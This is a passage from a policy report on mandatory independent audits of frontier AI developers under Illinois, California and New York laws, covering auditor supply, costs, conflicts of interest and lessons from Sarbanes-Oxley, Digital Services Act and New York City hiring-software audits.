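Brundage and colleagues put the staff of Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, at roughly 15 to 20. They also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less. Both have tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, but a developer probably could not hire a government agency as its auditor under a state law.

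The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) announced its launch in January 2026. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a think tank that is trying to make outside audits "effective and universal", but it does not plan to conduct audits itself. Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, spent seven years at OpenAI. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work.

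| Organization | Staff | Relevant experience | Obstacle to becoming a paid compliance auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Far more than the others | Financial audits and tests of internal controls | Would probably need outside experts in AI safety |
| METR | At least 32 | Reviews of developers' risk reports | Takes no money from AI companies |
| Apollo Research | About 15 to 20 | Tests of models for deception | Small and specialized |
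| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Tests of models before release | Government agency |
| AVERI | Budget for 14 | Research on how audits should work | Does not plan to conduct audits |

Wisor's suggestion therefore overstates the supply of auditors. The report of his remarks names METR, Transluce and AVERI as members of the forum. AVERI has ruled itself out, and METR would have to change its funding policy or work without a fee.

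Nobody in the table is known to have completed the kind of full compliance audit of a frontier developer that Illinois will require. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. But they counted METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

### How many auditors an annual mandate would need

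If eight developers each needed six auditors for twelve weeks a year, the audits would take 576 person-weeks, or the work of twelve full-time staff who each work 48 weeks a year.

Eight is a reasonable starting point for the number of developers. In February 2025, METR listed eight companies that had published frontier safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The list does not exactly match the Illinois law's revenue and computing thresholds. Some of the eight may not have trained a large enough model, and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba might qualify.

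The work per developer is harder to estimate. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring took one person three weeks. A similar test at OpenAI took two people three weeks, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. A full audit would take more than the six person-weeks of work at OpenAI because each test examined only one part of a company's safety work.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit with "limited assurance", in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit with "moderate assurance", in which the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly over several months, might cost $1 million or more. Assuming a person-week costs $10,000 including overheads, the limited audit would take 30 to 60 person-weeks and the moderate one 100 or more.

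| Scenario | Developers | Person-weeks per developer | Total person-weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow test like the one at OpenAI | 8 | 6 | 48 | 1 |
| Limited assurance | 8 | 30 to 60 | 240 to 480 | 5 to 10 |
| Six auditors for twelve weeks | 8 | 72 | 576 | 12 |
| Moderate assurance | 8 | 100 | 800 | 17 |
| Ten auditors for 26 weeks, more developers | 12 | 260 | 3,120 | 65 |

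A compliance audit probably belongs in the two rows with totals of 12 and 17 staff, because an auditor has to inspect records rather than accept the company's account of them. That is a small share of a workforce of a few hundred, but many of those people work for governments. It is about a quarter to a third of the roughly 50 people at METR and Apollo, and both organizations have other work to do.

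Demand for auditors could also peak above the annual average. If all eight developers started their first audits in January 2028, when the Illinois requirement begins, they would need 48 auditors at the same time. Spreading the audits over the year would avoid most of this peak.

Demand for auditors could grow if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the act would require very large developers to have a licensed organization assess whether their frameworks are adequate, and would separately require large developers to hire a compliance auditor. Fewer people have the skills to judge whether a framework is adequate than to check whether a company followed it, so the act would strain the supply of auditors more than the Illinois law does.

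Still, the estimates make it hard to argue that the total number of people is the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues similarly think outside assessors could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels of assurance by drawing on people from related fields, but could not immediately do so at the highest levels.

### Skill, access and standards

Kahn reports that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that AI auditing needs, and that AI companies often hire them away with lucrative offers.

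But not every member of an audit team needs that expertise. Illinois lets a firm meet the state's competence requirement through contractors, and Brundage told Kahn that he imagines "dream teams" drawn from audit firms, cybersecurity testing firms, AI safety nonprofits and universities. If a developer has promised a bioweapons test before each release, an accountant can check the date of the test and who approved the launch, while a biosecurity specialist must judge whether the test matched the one in the framework.

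If two of the six auditors on each team were specialists, eight developers would need 192 person-weeks of specialist work a year, or four full-time staff. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training graduate students and academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. In mixed teams, each organization may assume that another has checked a problem, so Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole report.

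Access is a separate problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and they rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment. The four companies that METR assessed each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of confidential information, but they did so voluntarily. Auditors can't solve this problem by hiring more staff, but a law that entitles them to unredacted records would remove much of it.

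The more access auditors have, the more their security matters. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Even so, developers have good reason to ask whether a small nonprofit can protect their unreleased models. Large audit firms will find it easier to meet a high security standard.

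The lack of agreed standards is the best-supported part of the opponents' case. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI has no "universally accepted or sufficiently granular" set of auditing criteria. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and covers their independence, access and freedom to choose methods. The standard makes it easier to trust an evaluator, but it does not specify how strong safeguards against bioweapons misuse should be.

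Missing standards matter less when an auditor only has to check whether a developer complied with its own framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the Illinois audit as modest because it checks only this kind of compliance and does not evaluate a model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a wider audit that covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the Illinois law. NetChoice objected that the bill did not define terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight."

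Vague frameworks cause a similar problem, which more auditors would not solve. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders have verified few company claims partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to verify.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came to a similar view in its analysis of SB 813, a bill to develop standards for AI auditors. It concluded from the trade groups' letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards apply, and how to ensure that auditors are independent and competent. The committee's amendments to SB 53 in 2025 had left most of these questions open.

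### Developers that choose and pay their auditors

An auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer that chooses and pays it. The Illinois ban on financial ties, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes, addresses only part of this problem. Illinois also bans fees that depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a ban necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

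The small number of developers makes this worse. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, independence rules typically treat a client as a threat once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. If one specialist firm audited all eight developers for equal fees and had no other clients, each developer would provide 12.5 percent of the firm's income, which is above the 10 percent limit. If two such firms divided the developers evenly, each client would provide 25 percent.

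A Big Four firm could easily meet these limits, because a $1 million audit would be a tiny part of its income. Its conflicts are more likely to come from consulting. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, and some of the audit work covered systems Andersen had helped design. An accounting firm that advises an AI developer on its safety framework could face the same conflict if it also audits the developer.

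An evaluator can refuse payment and still lack full independence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses substantial free computing credits from developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its four-company assessment the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. But METR acknowledged in that assessment that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the work.

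Before approving the release of its confidential information, any company could have left the exercise without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove or anonymize information about themselves, and METR set a relatively high bar for challenging these changes. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But an evaluator that depends on voluntary access has to consider whether the company will cooperate next time.

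Under an audit mandate, a developer could no longer refuse all outside scrutiny, but it could still replace a demanding auditor with a more lenient one. The mandate would therefore protect auditors as a group more than any individual auditor.

Another conflict arises when people move between developers and evaluators. Someone who has built safety systems at an AI company knows where to look for problems, but may also own shares in the company or hope to work there again. According to Brundage and colleagues, many frontier AI experts hold such shares, and former employees of private companies can find it hard to sell them quickly. Excluding all these people could leave too few qualified auditors.

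### What the remedies would cost

Most of the proposed safeguards come from financial auditing, which has many more auditors. The table lists the main proposals that Brundage and colleagues discuss and how each would likely affect a small profession.

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost in speed or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Publish conflicts of interest and contract terms | Readers can judge the auditor's independence | Little delay, but the developer still chooses the auditor |
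| Bar lead auditors from owning shares in the client | Removes a direct personal stake | Excludes some former employees from leading audits |
| Require a waiting period between jobs at developers and auditors | Makes favors for a past or future employer less likely | Keeps out people with recent inside knowledge |
| Limit the share of income from one client | Makes it easier to lose a client | Specialist firms may be unable to comply |
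| Restrict consulting for audit clients | Stops auditors from checking their own advice | May exclude accounting firms that already advise developers |
| Pay auditors through a levy, an insurer or a public fund | Removes direct payment by the developer | Takes time to set up and may need legislation |
| Accredit auditors and inspect their work | Deters careless or lenient audits | Needs a new body, and may shrink the pool at first |

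Brundage and colleagues suggest relaxing the rules for people who do not lead the audit. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, as long as the audit team disclosed this. The lead auditor still could not hold shares directly in the company. This seems a sensible compromise for a small field, although the lead auditor could just sign what a subcontractor with a conflict of interest had written.

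Changing who pays auditors would leave more of them available, because it would not disqualify any. If a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million, a fund financed by a levy on the eight developers would need about $8 million a year. But the levy would not be enough to make auditors independent if each developer could still choose its own. The fund's managers would have to assign auditors, or at least limit a developer's power to replace them.

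In June 2026, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent, and suggested exploring a licensing system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Brundage and colleagues want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but recommend none in particular because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

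Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from AI companies. METR refuses it, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work". METR's approach depends on donors and would be hard to expand into a profession that every developer must use. Fees from developers can support more audit firms, but they make rules on conflicts of interest more important.

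Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. The new body could set standards and withdraw auditors' credentials. However, the accounting board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who followed procedures but gave too little attention to larger problems, so an AI version would probably catch some poor auditors but not eliminate superficial audits.

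### Whether the mandate or the auditors should come first

NetChoice asked Illinois legislators to remove the audit requirement or to commission an independent study of whether the necessary auditors and standards existed or could realistically be developed. Under the second option, audits would begin only after the study was complete and the "necessary foundational elements" were in place. NetChoice argued that audits without these elements would give the appearance of accountability without any real ability to assess compliance.

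An audit firm that must report by a fixed date, with no agreed method, may produce a long description of company policies and a reassuring conclusion. Customers and regulators might then trust the developer more than the evidence justifies. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, also warn that asking auditors to do the impossible encourages them to cut corners.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights disagrees, arguing that the 2028 start date gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, and that the law will encourage the growth of expertise, standards and methods. An accounting firm has little reason to hire AI safety specialists until a law guarantees that there will be clients for them.

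Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large corporate customers might insist on audits even without a mandate. But this pressure would not affect every developer equally. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers do not focus on selling to businesses, and some may gain a short-term advantage by cutting corners.

The field has grown quickly without a US audit mandate. Since October 2025, METR has published five reviews of company risk reports, evaluators have set up a forum and written a standard, and AVERI has started work. However, donors paid for much of this growth, and participation has been uneven. All five METR reviews concerned Anthropic, which had agreed to them. Auditors can develop methods under voluntary arrangements, but they can do little to examine a company that doesn't want to take part.

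METR published the first of those reviews on October 28, 2025, after both states had removed their audit clauses. The shortage of auditors was a good reason to delay New York's requirement, which could have begun in March 2026 without any state standards. It was a much weaker reason to delete California's, which would not have begun until 2030 and required auditors to answer a narrower question.

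Requiring audits only after a finding that enough auditors exist would avoid an impossible deadline. But developers control much of the access and information that evaluators need to improve their methods, so a developer that dislikes audits would have a reason to delay them by providing less of both.

A fixed start date would avoid that incentive, especially if a state agency had to publish an audit method well beforehand. If early audits covered only questions auditors can answer from records, audit firms would have a reason to hire and train staff without having to certify things they cannot yet measure.

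### The European exception when no evaluator is available

According to Brundage and colleagues, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, at least to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Kahn writes that developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must also give external evaluators free access for testing.

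To use the exception, a developer must start looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call. If the search fails, the developer must treat the lack of an outside evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code has a separate exception for models that are similar enough to one already shown to be safe.

The rule covers model evaluations, so it does not require anyone to check whether a company followed its own safety framework. It also does not bind companies that have not signed the Code. In January 2026, these included Meta and Chinese AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

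The European approach keeps the duty but makes an exception for a real shortage of evaluators. Developers could abuse this exception because they run the search. For example, a developer could offer evaluators ten days with a model and forbid them to publish their findings. If several qualified groups refused, the developer could then report that it had found nobody suitable. A state that added a similar exception to an audit mandate could require the developer to publish the terms it offered and tell the regulator which firms declined and why.

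## What audits cost, and what existing audit mandates have produced

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the audits in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law would cost a developer. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047 on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, predicts that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or leave, but it attributes this to uncertainty about liability and does not estimate the cost of the audit. The California Department of Justice's estimates for SB 53 covered the state's own spending, and the reported concerns about cost in New York included no figure.

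Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one costs $1 million or more. These are the best figures available, but they were not estimated for the audits in any of these bills.

### Fees, staff time, security and leaks

The auditor's fee is the easiest audit cost to compare with a developer's size. Illinois covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first percentage column below shows roughly the heaviest burden each fee could impose.

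| Auditor's fee | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| $5 million | 1% | 0.05% |
| $20 million | 4% | 0.2% |

These fees are illustrative, because no developer has yet paid for an audit under a state frontier AI law. A $20 million fee would hurt a company near the threshold, but at $10,000 per person-week it would pay for about 42 people working all year, far more than a compliance audit should need.

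Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, so a developer facing a $5 million audit might save money by skipping it once, if it were willing to accept the publicity and the higher penalties for later violations.

Staff time for an audit could cost as much as the auditor's fee. The best evidence comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reviews data from a 2013 survey, which suggest that auditors' fees made up almost half of companies' spending on section 404 compliance and internal work made up most of the rest. If AI audits followed the same pattern, a $1 million fee would mean a total cost of a little over $2 million.

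Some of that internal work would be necessary without an audit, because a developer that must follow its own safety framework needs records of its tests and decisions. The audit adds the time spent finding documents, answering questions and disputing draft findings. GAO notes that companies may not fully record this time.

*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports that the federal government expected a proposed AI reporting rule, a lighter duty than an audit, to take 333 hours of staff time, or about eight weeks of one person's work. AEI suspected that this was too low and asked three chatbots for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. These guesses are weak evidence, and one was below the official figure. An audit would probably take longer than filing a report because an auditor can ask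 follow-up questions.

Secure access costs money too. A developer that makes auditors read documents on its premises, as Illinois allows, must provide a room, restricted computers and someone to supervise. The auditor will also work more slowly, which raises the fee.

A leak is unlikely but could be very expensive. Suppose a leak of its confidential records would cost a developer $500 million, and giving an auditor access raises the chance of a leak by one in a thousand each year. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, about the same as the fee for a limited audit. If the added chance were one in a hundred, the expected cost would be $5 million a year. Nobody has good data on the cost of a leak or the added risk, so a developer and a legislator could reach very different estimates in good faith.

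A leak could also harm the public, for example if the records described how testers got around a model's safeguards against bioweapons misuse. But a compliance auditor can do most of the job without access to the model's weights, which are probably the most valuable thing a thief could take.

Audits also create a legal risk for developers. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review which audit communications are privileged. Company lawyers will reasonably see this as a drawback, but giving regulators and courts such information is one of the main reasons for a state to require audits.

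### When an audit could delay a release

A yearly audit does not by itself delay a model's release. Under SB 1047, for example, a developer could have hired its auditor after the release.

Delaying a model's release could easily cost a developer more than the audit itself. If a new model would raise a company's annual revenue of $10 billion by 5 percent, each month of delay would cost about $42 million in sales.

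An audit would cause that kind of delay if the law required the auditor's approval before release, as the June 2024 version of SB 1047 did. It could also cause delay if a developer promised in its framework not to release another model until it had fixed any problems an auditor found.

A critical audit report could also have delayed a release under the final text of SB 1047, which banned unreasonably risky releases. Suppose an auditor wrote in May that a developer's safeguards against bioweapons misuse were inadequate, and the developer planned to release a stronger model with the same safeguards in June. The developer's lawyers would have struggled to defend that release as reasonable. The audit would have delayed the model by finding a problem that the law already required the developer to deal with.

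Audits can also take staff time away from launches. If five biosecurity specialists each spend one day a week with the auditor in the month before a release, they have about 20 fewer person-days for release testing. A developer can avoid most of this loss by scheduling the audit between launches.

### Internal-control audits under Sarbanes-Oxley

Three existing mandates give some evidence of what happens when a law makes companies hire auditors.

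| | Sarbanes-Oxley section 404(b) | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | United States | European Union | New York City |
| First audits | 2004 | Reports published in 2024 | 2023 |
| Who must have one | Larger public companies | Online services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Employers that use automated hiring tools |
| What the auditor checks | Controls over financial reporting | Compliance with the act | Differences in outcomes by race and sex |

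Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess the controls meant to keep its financial reports accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine that assessment, but exempts many smaller and newer companies. The Illinois AI law likewise requires an outside audit, while California's SB 53 does not.

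The exemption lets researchers estimate how much the outside check adds to a company's audit fees. GAO tracked fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year companies lost the exemption. The median increase was $80,000 the year before, possibly because some companies prepared early, and $47,000 the year after. A separate analysis of 96 companies controlled for revenue and found that those without an exemption paid 19 percent more in audit fees than exempt companies. GAO cautions that these samples do not represent all public companies.

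The dollar amounts are a poor guide to the price of an AI audit, because section 404(b) added work for auditors who were already examining these companies' accounts. A frontier developer's first compliance auditor would have no earlier audit to build on.

One study that GAO reviewed found that companies that became subject to the requirement between 2004 and 2007 saw their audit fees rise by more than 50 percent that year, compared with about 8 percent for companies already covered. In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board removed procedures it considered unnecessary from its standard for these audits. A later study by Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff, summarized by Compliance Week, concluded that section 404(b) costs had fallen since the early years.

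Not everyone agrees that costs stayed down. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing the company's controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. This person blamed the oversight board's demands, but the board's officials said their standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be right, because auditors who fear a bad inspection may do more than the standard requires.

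Small companies paid the most relative to their revenue. According to IAS Plus' *US GAO report on SOx impact on small public companies* (2006), the smallest companies complying with section 404 paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for the largest. For a developer just above the Illinois threshold, a $5 million audit would be close to the first ratio and a $1 million audit close to the second. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest public companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Illinois has avoided much of this problem by exempting small developers from the start.

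The mandate did not create much competition to audit the largest companies. Some small companies moved from the largest audit firms to mid-size and smaller ones, but GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* concluded that growth among smaller firms was unlikely to reduce concentration in the market for auditing large companies. Frontier developers need auditors that can handle large, complicated clients, so they may also have few firms to choose from.

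The evidence on audit quality is mixed. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their financial statements. Auditors had given 34 percent of them an adverse opinion on their controls while the statements were wrong or in the year before. The other 66 percent had received a favorable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. The study could not count errors that companies fixed early because they expected an audit, so the 66 percent figure is not the share of all problems that auditors miss.

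Comparisons between exempt and covered companies are also inconclusive. According to SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, small exempt companies made material corrections at an average rate of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.7 percent for mid-size companies that had the audit. Newer exempt companies had a rate of 4 percent, but young companies may make more mistakes with or without an auditor. The SEC staff study still found that financial reporting was more reliable when an auditor was involved.

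Sarbanes-Oxley auditors have advantages that AI auditors will lack for some time, including detailed accounting rules and thousands of companies to learn from. Accounting errors also tend to show up eventually in corrected financial statements, which researchers can use to grade the auditors. If an AI auditor overlooked a skipped bioweapons test and nobody misused the model, the mistake might never be discovered.

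### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer comparison because it covers a small number of large technology companies that write their own risk assessments and hire their own auditors. The audit duty depends on size. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining VLOP* that designation "is not a finding of wrongdoing".

In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The service has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will therefore probably undergo a European audit before its first one in Illinois, although the European audit will cover matters such as illegal content and the protection of children.

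There is little public information about what these audits cost. Before the act passed, EU officials expected each very large platform to pay between €55,000 and €545,000 a year. The European Commission's internal reviewers had called an earlier draft's assessment of compliance costs "insufficient" (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2020). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which also opposed SB 53, puts the cost to US companies at $750 million a year (*New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies*), but that figure covers everything they do to comply with the act, not just audits.

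California's legislators worried about a shortage of auditors. In the first round of European audits, all 19 services found an auditor, although they had few to choose from. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, counted 17 audits by three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The consulting firm FTI audited X, formerly Twitter. Bri, HaeB and colleagues (2024) reported in *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* that a company called Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

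By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services subject to the duty that year had published an audit report, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The shopping platform Temu and a pornography site had not.

KPMG found that results improved between the first two rounds:

| Auditors' opinions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
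| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. KPMG audits several of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. The percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The 2025 figures also include services audited for the first time, and X had replaced its most critical auditor.

Of the 23 services audited in 2025, 19 still received a negative overall opinion. A service can fail overall because of a few duties out of dozens, so the overall opinion does little to separate careful companies from careless ones. Illinois may avoid this problem because its standard is whether a developer has "substantially" complied.

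Auditors did best with specific rules. One provision requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a complaint and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, auditors gave 43 percent of services a negative opinion on their compliance with it. The audit reports also revealed how companies interpreted vague terms. One showed that Facebook treated 72 hours as "timely" for handling certain complaints (Holznagel 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* judged the audits more useful on average than the companies' own assessments.

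The auditors did much less with the broad duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. According to Albert, they mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork met the law's formal requirements. At least three recommended clearer policies on when to do a new risk assessment, without saying whether the platform should already have done one.

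Holznagel attributes part of this caution to the auditors' contracts. EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and its report on Facebook often used the wording of the law, or Meta's own definition of a term, as the standard for the audit. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed and operated. An auditor under the first version of the RAISE Act could have handled "unreasonable risk" the same way, by reporting the developer's definition and checking that the developer had applied it.

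Technical testing was thin as well. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on rules about recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors used a general assurance standard based on techniques such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, which suits controls that stay the same from day to day. Algorithms, however, can behave differently from their documentation. The paper cites research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34 percent of the videos TikTok showed these accounts, it said it had recommended the video because the user had commented on similar ones.

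They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. The equivalent at a frontier developer would be for the auditor to rerun a sample of the developer's safety tests, but no state audit clause clearly entitles an auditor to do that.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the first reports from all 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. Readers have trouble judging the verification for themselves. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the third-round documents, which appeared in late 2026, as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and introduced an AI tool for searching them.

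X's case is the most worrying one for anyone designing an AI audit. Albert reports that X's auditor, FTI, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found, for instance, that X could not produce a risk assessment it said it had carried out. X declined to follow the recommendations on those duties, citing an ongoing Commission investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation.

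BDO was following guidance from an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The coalition argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, and he sees no legal basis for withholding conclusions.

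A state could have the same problem. If the Illinois attorney general began investigating a developer for skipping a safety test, the developer's auditor might decline to say whether the test took place. Legislators could prevent this by requiring auditors to reach a conclusion on every duty from the evidence they have seen. They could also require a developer that changes auditors to publish its reasons and let the outgoing auditor respond. Neither rule would need more auditors or a better science of AI evaluation.

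### Hiring-software audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has a much clearer test than the DSA but has had far more trouble with compliance. Since July 2023, employers that use automated software to screen candidates for jobs in the city have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

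The auditor mainly calculates the ratio between different groups' selection rates. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor makes similar calculations for race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Few employers published anything. About two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found public results from five companies with the help of tips from lawyers and auditors. In a larger study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

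The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the law or exempt from it, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty. An employer that receives an embarrassing audit result also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

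In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential noncompliance that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive enforcement. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

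Good data on auditors' fees and on how many firms entered the market are hard to find. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to Langley. An employer that expected nobody to check had little financial reason to pay for an audit.

Frontier developers would be much harder to overlook than employers in New York City. The city has a vast number of employers and no list of those using the software, whereas an attorney general can name most of the companies that train frontier models and see which ones have not filed a report. Illinois also requires large developers to register certain details with the state. But some of the facts that determine whether its law applies are private, including how much computing power a company used to train a model. A new developer near the threshold could decide that it was exempt, and the state might have to accept that judgment if it had no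 way to check training records.

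## State schemes to register or designate AI auditors

The European Union and New York City required companies to hire auditors and left the auditing profession to develop in response. California has started by regulating the people who audit AI systems. Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that do this, and neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 has the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, for developers who choose to use them.

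### What AB 1405 requires of auditors

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025, about five months before the privacy committee she chairs added an audit clause to SB 53. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open a register of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

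A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The new definition includes voluntary audits, while the 2025 version applied only to audits that a state statute required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a firm that checks in 2029 whether a developer did so will probably have to register. The definition doesn't mention payment, so a university group doing the same work for free might have to register too. Read literally, the rule could also apply to a company's internal audit team.

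To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and files:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations
- a description of its services in up to 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the audit standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable

The agency publishes this information, though auditors may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number, so registration falls well short of accreditation. The register must carry a notice that a listing is not a state endorsement. But auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements, and some customers will probably mistake them for one.

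The conduct rules are more demanding. An auditor may not accept an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count. It may not audit a system or control that it designed or operated for the client. Team members may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or audit matters for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

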